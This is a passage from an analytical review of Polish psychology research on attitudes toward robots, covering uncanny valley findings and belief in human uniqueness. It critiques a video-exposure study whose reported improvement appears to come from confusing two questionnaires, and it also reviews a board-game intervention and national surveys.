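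Movement is a less convincing explanation. The café characters walked and waved, and Mori expected movement to deepen the uncanny valley, but Ratajczyk cites a 2014 experiment by Piwek and colleagues that did not confirm this.

The café result may also be partly luck. It is a single moderate correlation in a modest sample, and nobody in the group has yet reported repeating it. A 2015 study by MacDorman and Entezari, which the team cite, offers some support, as people who drew a sharper line between humans and robots also found robots eerier. Research on a related trait is more mixed. *The Topography of the Uncanny Valley and Individuals' Need for Structure* reports that people who respond badly to a lack of structure showed a deeper valley in one experiment, but not in another that used only three levels of human-likeness; the café study used only four.

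Ratajczyk and colleagues suggest that uncanny valley studies may disagree because, when many participants hold weak beliefs in human uniqueness, the valley may become too flat for a study to detect. They think this is a particular risk with students, who are less religious than most people and take part in a large share of psychology experiments.

The café study's participants were mostly students of psychology and cognitive science, with an average age of 20.5, and 74 of the 94 were women. Their median BHNU score was 26 on a scale from 6 to 42, or 4.3 per statement, where 4 is neutral. Two Portuguese samples studied by Giger and colleagues averaged 5.5 and 5.1 per statement. Many people in the café study's "high" group were therefore fairly mild believers in human uniqueness, and a sample with stronger convictions might show a larger effect.

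But the Portuguese figures don't support the claim about students, because the sample made up mostly of students had a higher average than the sample made up mostly of non-students. The suggestion also does little to explain the 2019 result, because BHNU scores in that study varied enough to correlate with expected stress. The flattening idea is about the depth of the valley, meaning how much eerier Ybot is than its neighbours. The team could test it more directly by checking whether that difference grows with BHNU, instead of correlating BHNU with each character's rating separately.

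### Is this Mori's valley?

The team interpret Ybot's high rating as an uncanny valley. But Ybot was the second least humanlike of the four, and the café had no almost-human android of the kind Mori had in mind.

Other research also puts the lowest point closer to the mechanical end than Mori did. In *Uncanny but not confusing* (2020), Mathur, Reichling and colleagues had 358 people at six colleges and universities in four countries rate photographs of 122 real robots and 60 humans for human-likeness and likability. The least likable faces were mostly mechanical, about 38% of the way from "extremely mechanical" to "extremely human-like". Ybot's position on the scale is therefore no reason to dismiss the café result.

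The same data weaken the explanation from human uniqueness. If robots threaten people by blurring the line between human and machine, the most disturbing ones should be near that line. Mathur and colleagues located it by asking participants to sort each face quickly as "robot" or "human". Participants were evenly split about 71% of the way along the scale, far from the least likable faces, which they almost always sorted as robots. On average, people did not dislike the most ambiguous faces.

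Ratajczyk, Dakowski and Łupkowski suggest that the line that matters is social, not perceptual. A viewer may have no doubt that Ybot is a robot and still find it humanlike enough to be a candidate for membership of the human group, which a believer in human uniqueness would resent. They say that their results cannot settle the matter. The proposal would explain why the belief mattered for Ybot and not for Brian, who looks like a person. But until someone measures where the social line falls, independently of where the unease occurs, the proposal could fit a valley almost anywhere.

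Kim, de Visser and Phillips (2022), in *Two uncanny valleys*, offer a different way to reconcile Ybot with Mori. If they are right, Ybot would fall in a valley for moderately humanlike robots, and Mori's almost-human figures would fall in a second one. Ratajczyk discusses this proposal in the thesis and notes that the two valleys may have different causes.

If so, the café result applies only to the less humanlike valley. The threat account makes its clearest prediction about the more humanlike valley, where a machine comes closest to passing for a person. The group has not yet tested whether people who believe in human uniqueness find such a machine especially eerie.

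## Can exposure improve attitudes, and what follows for public acceptance?

If people are uneasy about robots mainly because they have seen so few, showing them robots should reduce their unease, whatever they believe about human nature. Łupkowski and Jański-Mały tested this with about a minute of video and reported a large improvement in attitudes.

Their reasoning is attractive. When people answer a questionnaire about robots in general, they fall back on ideas from films and news stories. A video of a current machine gives them a real example to think about instead. If a minute of footage makes people noticeably less nervous, then videos, games or computer simulations could prepare the public for robots cheaply and easily on a large scale, without anyone having to supply the robots themselves.

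### The video study

Sixty-six people aged 17 to 45 took part, 40 of them women. Half were cognitive science students, who received course credit. Over the Christmas holidays of 2018, all participants filled in two questionnaires online, NATIR (negative attitudes toward interacting with robots) and BHNU (belief in human nature uniqueness). At least two weeks later the researchers invited them back, and 50 returned. Of these, 28 watched a video of Boston Dynamics' humanoid Atlas crossing rough ground and avoiding obstacles, and 22 watched one of Honda's Asimo singing and making dance movements with its hands. Neither video had narration. All 50 then answered the NATIR questions again.

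The researchers had made four predictions:

- People with a stronger belief in human uniqueness would have more negative attitudes. They did, with a correlation of 0.36 at the first sitting.
- Women would score higher than men on both scales. They did.
- Atlas and Asimo would leave viewers with different attitudes. The NATIR means were 22.3 after Atlas and 18.4 after Asimo, but the difference was not significant (p = .095).
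- NATIR scores would be lower after the video. The reported mean fell from 29.54 to 19.90, with a p value of about four in a billion.

A fall of 9.6 points is an average of 1.6 points for each of the six statements, which is a lot for one minute of video.

Łupkowski and Jański-Mały acknowledge several limits. No group answered the questionnaire twice without seeing a video, so they can't rule out that repeating it changed the answers. They did not test people again later to see whether the effect lasted, or ask whether anyone had come across robots between the two sittings. They also told participants the aim of the study before each part, so some people may have guessed how their answers were expected to change.

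Such a fall could also be ambiguous, because NATIR doesn't specify the kind of robot. Someone who thought of the Terminator in December and Asimo in January could give much calmer answers without having changed their mind about either. The researchers expected the video to work partly this way, by directing people's attention to modern machines.

The lack of a significant difference between the two videos is weak evidence that the choice of robot doesn't matter. The researchers dropped six Atlas viewers at random to make the groups equal in size, which their test did not require. This left a gap of 3.9 points, with a margin of error of about 4.6. Judging by the overall mean, the gap was nearer 2.7 with all 50 people included. It was in the expected direction, since earlier research suggested that people find Asimo friendlier. The YouTube comments that Ratajczyk analysed were also more positive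 about Asimo, with an average sentiment score of 0.60 compared with −0.09 for Atlas, though individual comments varied far more than the averages did. However, Pochwatko and colleagues, who also showed people one of several robots before the questionnaire, reported an effect of the robot's appearance only among professionals.

### Did attitudes improve at all?

The reported fall cannot be right if the paper's other figures are. The table of first-sitting scores gives a NATIR mean of 17.83 for all 66 people. Even if the 16 who dropped out had all given the lowest possible score of 6, the other 50 could have averaged no more than 21.6, not the reported 29.54. The fall could therefore have been at most about 1.7 points.

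However, 29.54 does fit the other questionnaire, the BHNU. The 66 participants had a mean BHNU score of 29.09, with a standard deviation of 8.36, close to the 8.42 for the supposed pre-test NATIR scores. If 29.54 is the returners' BHNU mean, the people who dropped out averaged about 27.7, which is unremarkable. It looks as if someone mixed up two columns and compared BHNU scores from before the video with NATIR scores from after it.

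The correlations suggest the same mistake. Łupkowski and Jański-Mały report that among the 50 returners, BHNU correlated at 0.36 with NATIR at the first sitting and at 0.85 with NATIR after the video. They call this interesting, but the second figure is hard to believe because, given how reliable the two questionnaires are, 0.85 is about as high as any correlation between them could be. They would have to be measuring nearly the same thing. A correlation that high would be natural if the same people had answered the same questionnaire twice. The p value for the fall also implies that the supposed pre-test NATIR scores correlated at only about 0.32 with the post-test scores, which is low for one questionnaire given twice within weeks but about right for BHNU and NATIR.

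The table's labels may also be the wrong way round, in which case the fall is real. One passage in the paper supports this. The table below shows how the paper labels the two sets of scores in different places.

| Part of the paper | Scores averaging about 18 | Scores averaging about 29 |
|---|---|---|
| First-sitting scores, 66 people | NATIR: 17.83 | BHNU: 29.09 |
| Comparison of women and men | NATIR: 19.15 (women), 15.81 (men) | BHNU: 31.32 (women) |
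| Division into two video groups | BHNU: 17.91 and 17.76 | NATIR: 27.82 and 30.36 |
| Before-and-after comparison, 50 people | | NATIR: 29.54 |

The labels conflict, and counting which version appears more often won't settle which is correct. Scores from other samples help more. If the table is mislabelled, these participants averaged 17.83 on BHNU, or about 3 per statement, so they tended to disagree that robots will never have consciousness or morality. The median in the group's 2023 virtual café study was 26, in a sample that was also mostly students. The 37 school pupils tested by Łupkowski and Wasielewska (2019), in *The Cooperative Board Game THREE*, averaged about 27 before the activity. This sample could differ from both, but a BHNU mean of 29 fits those scores much better than one of 18.

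Mislabelling also doesn't explain the correlations. If the scores averaging 29 were really NATIR scores, people's attitudes before the video would barely predict their attitudes afterwards, while their beliefs about human uniqueness would predict them almost perfectly.

The reported improvement therefore probably comes from comparing two different questionnaires. If the table's labels are correct, women's average NATIR score rose from 19.15 before the video to 21.27 after it, and men's rose from 15.81 to 16.88. Attitudes may have become slightly more negative, although some of the rise could be due to the 16 people who missed the second sitting. Their absence could explain all of it only if they had averaged about 11.4 the first time, well below everyone else.

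All this is an inference from published figures, and checking the raw data would quickly confirm or refute it. The journal's page for Łupkowski and Jański-Mały's paper shows no correction. Until one appears or someone reanalyses the data, the study should not count as evidence that a short video improves attitudes.

### The gender difference

The finding that women have more negative attitudes than men is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on comparing the two sittings. The gap in NATIR was 3.3 points at the first sitting, which was only just significant (p = .0495), and 4.4 points at the second. Other studies have found the same pattern.

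The difference between men and women in BHNU is smaller than the paper reports. The paper lists a mean of 15.81, a standard deviation of 5.25 and a median of 15.50 for men, which are the same as their NATIR figures, presumably because of a copying error. The overall mean and the women's mean together imply that men averaged about 25.7, which makes the gap 5.7 points instead of 15.5. The difference would still be significant.

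To explain the difference in attitudes between men and women, Piçarra and colleagues suggest that men think of industrial robots and women of robots in the home. Other researchers point to upbringing, or to women's stronger belief in human uniqueness. The 2020 figures allow a rough check on that last explanation. If the correlation between BHNU and NATIR is 0.36, a 5.7-point gap in belief would predict a gap of about 1.8 points in attitude. That is roughly half the gap the researchers found, so belief could be only part of the reason.

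### Other kinds of exposure

Wasielewska's thesis study, which had a comparison group, found no shift in general attitudes after a film of a robot. It is better evidence about short films than the 2020 video study, which had the opposite result but no comparison group.

Maj, Sawicki and Samson (2023), in *Ready or Not*, list several studies in which exposure apparently did improve attitudes. Polish teachers and therapists of children with disabilities became favourable after seeing a film of a robot taking part in educational activities with a child. Residents of a retirement home became more positive about care robots after half an hour with one. Other researchers reported improvements after people learned to program robots or helped to develop a prototype. In most of these cases, unlike when people watch Atlas run through a wood, they did something with a robot or saw it do a job that mattered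 to them.

The evidence on how fiction affects attitudes toward robots is conflicting. Maj and colleagues cite a finding that people who watch science fiction films are more likely to fear autonomous robots and AI, while Ratajczyk cites one linking robot films to more positive attitudes. Both findings are correlations, and people choose what they watch, so neither shows that the films changed their attitudes.

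Łupkowski has also tried a more involved kind of exposure. In 2015 he designed THREE, a cooperative board game based on Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. The laws require a robot to protect humans, obey them unless this would cause harm, and preserve itself if the other two laws allow it. Players act as humanoid robots with limited fuel, searching for three lost astronauts. They win or lose together, and a moderator makes sure they discuss each problem before acting.

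Some cards pose moral dilemmas. In one, the team meets a noisy scientist who is putting the mission at risk. They may not harm him, and abandoning him could do so, but keeping him endangers the astronauts. In another, they meet an android that has a human brain and a robotic body and is short of oxygen and fuel. Every player must give up a unit of fuel to help it, so they have to decide whether it counts as a human under the laws.

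Łupkowski and Wasielewska evaluated the game with pupils whose average age was 13. Eighteen played it and 19 instead had a lesson on the Three Laws that included one of the dilemmas. All the pupils answered the BHNU questions before and after. The players' mean fell from 25.9 to 24.8 (p = .056) and the other pupils' from 27.9 to 26.6 (p = .30). The mean fell slightly more after the lesson, so the comparison gives no evidence that the game had a larger effect.

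The researchers nevertheless conclude that the game affected the players' beliefs, because the fall becomes significant (p = .020) without one subgroup of three players. They say they excluded these three because their results stood out and a different researcher had run their session. But the published means imply that the three pupils' scores rose by about a point on average, and removing people who moved in the opposite direction usually makes an effect look stronger. Łupkowski and Wasielewska do say that their groups were small and that readers should be cautious.

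Pupils who changed an answer had to explain why, and they most often changed their answers on consciousness and morality. One wrote, "We can teach robots what is good and bad." Another had been struck by the android with the human brain. These pupils had thought about the questions, which was the purpose of the game. But they had also spent the session playing robots that reason about right and wrong, in a story where such robots exist. A lower BHNU score afterwards may show only that they accepted the story. The score also measures a belief about what robots could become, and does not directly measure whether a child would be comfortable with one.

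### Polish opinion beyond the student samples

Łupkowski's conclusions about acceptance are mostly practical. He and Jański-Mały argue that it may be possible to influence attitudes without real robots, and they call for larger and more varied samples. Wasielewska and Łupkowski add that knowing people's attitudes can help designers adapt robots to users' culture, age and preferences, and can help trace prejudices that come from science fiction. These conclusions do not predict how the Polish public will receive robots, and samples made up largely of psychology and cognitive science students could not support such a prediction.

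Students' attitudes seem to vary with their field of study. *Psychological Predictors of Public Attitudes Toward Social Robots*, a 2026 conference talk by Łukasik, Maj and colleagues, reports two studies. The first compared students across disciplines using NARS and BHNU. Engineering and technology students were more positive and cooperative toward AI, while students of the social sciences and humanities reported more discomfort and anxiety about AI that resembles people or interacts socially. In the second study, with a broader Polish sample, attitudes were cautious but not hostile, and people were more accepting of robots that seemed useful and not too human. The published abstract gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it shows the direction of these differences but not how large they are.

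Maj and colleagues surveyed 1,044 adults from an online panel, chosen to match the Polish population in gender, age and size of home town, and asked mainly about robots at work. Women were less willing than men to see robots replace people and more worried about jobs. The difference was modest. A randomly chosen man would be more willing to accept replacement than a randomly chosen woman about 60% of the time, counting ties as half. Women were also slightly less accepting of robots making autonomous decisions.

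But women and men expressed almost identical emotions toward robots, and did not differ significantly in accepting them in customer service, emergency work or professions such as medicine and law. This narrows the student findings. A woman who scores higher on NATIR may be no more hostile to a robot receptionist than a man is, but much more worried about what happens to the human receptionist.

People who considered themselves knowledgeable about robotics were more accepting on several questions. Maj and colleagues take this to show how important public education is, but the survey can't establish that, because people who already like robots are more likely to read about them, the respondents rated their own knowledge, and the analysis did not adjust for gender.

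Manual workers were more accepting of robots in customer service jobs such as waiting tables and delivering parcels, although the researchers had expected them to be more hostile. The researchers suggest that people with physically tiring work may see robots as a relief. They also write that manual workers were more accepting of robot autonomy, but the difference on that question was not significant. The significant difference was on whether robots should become full and equal members of society, and manual workers were again slightly more favourable.

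Other Polish surveys suggest that people accept robots more readily as equipment than as companions. According to Przegląd Techniczny's *What do Poles think about robots*, half of respondents said they could like a robot, but only 18% thought they could befriend one, and a third said they could not form any emotional relationship with one. Radio Poland's *BALANCE Poles and machines* describes research by SWPS University and IDEAS NCBR in which Poles were more willing to accept robots that serve them than ones that control them.

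Attitudes toward AI without a body may be different again. Juranek and Pochwatko cite cross-national studies in which Poles are among the nations that most trust and approve of AI. In their own sample, 332 volunteers averaged 3.1 on a five-point scale of attitudes toward AI, close to neutral. Men scored about a third of a point higher than women, but age, gender, education and place of residence together explained only 8% of the variation. People who dreaded dealing with robots also tended to be anxious about AI, with a correlation of 0.80. Even with such a close connection in one sample, a country could be fairly trusting of AI as a whole while many of its people remain wary of a robot in the room.
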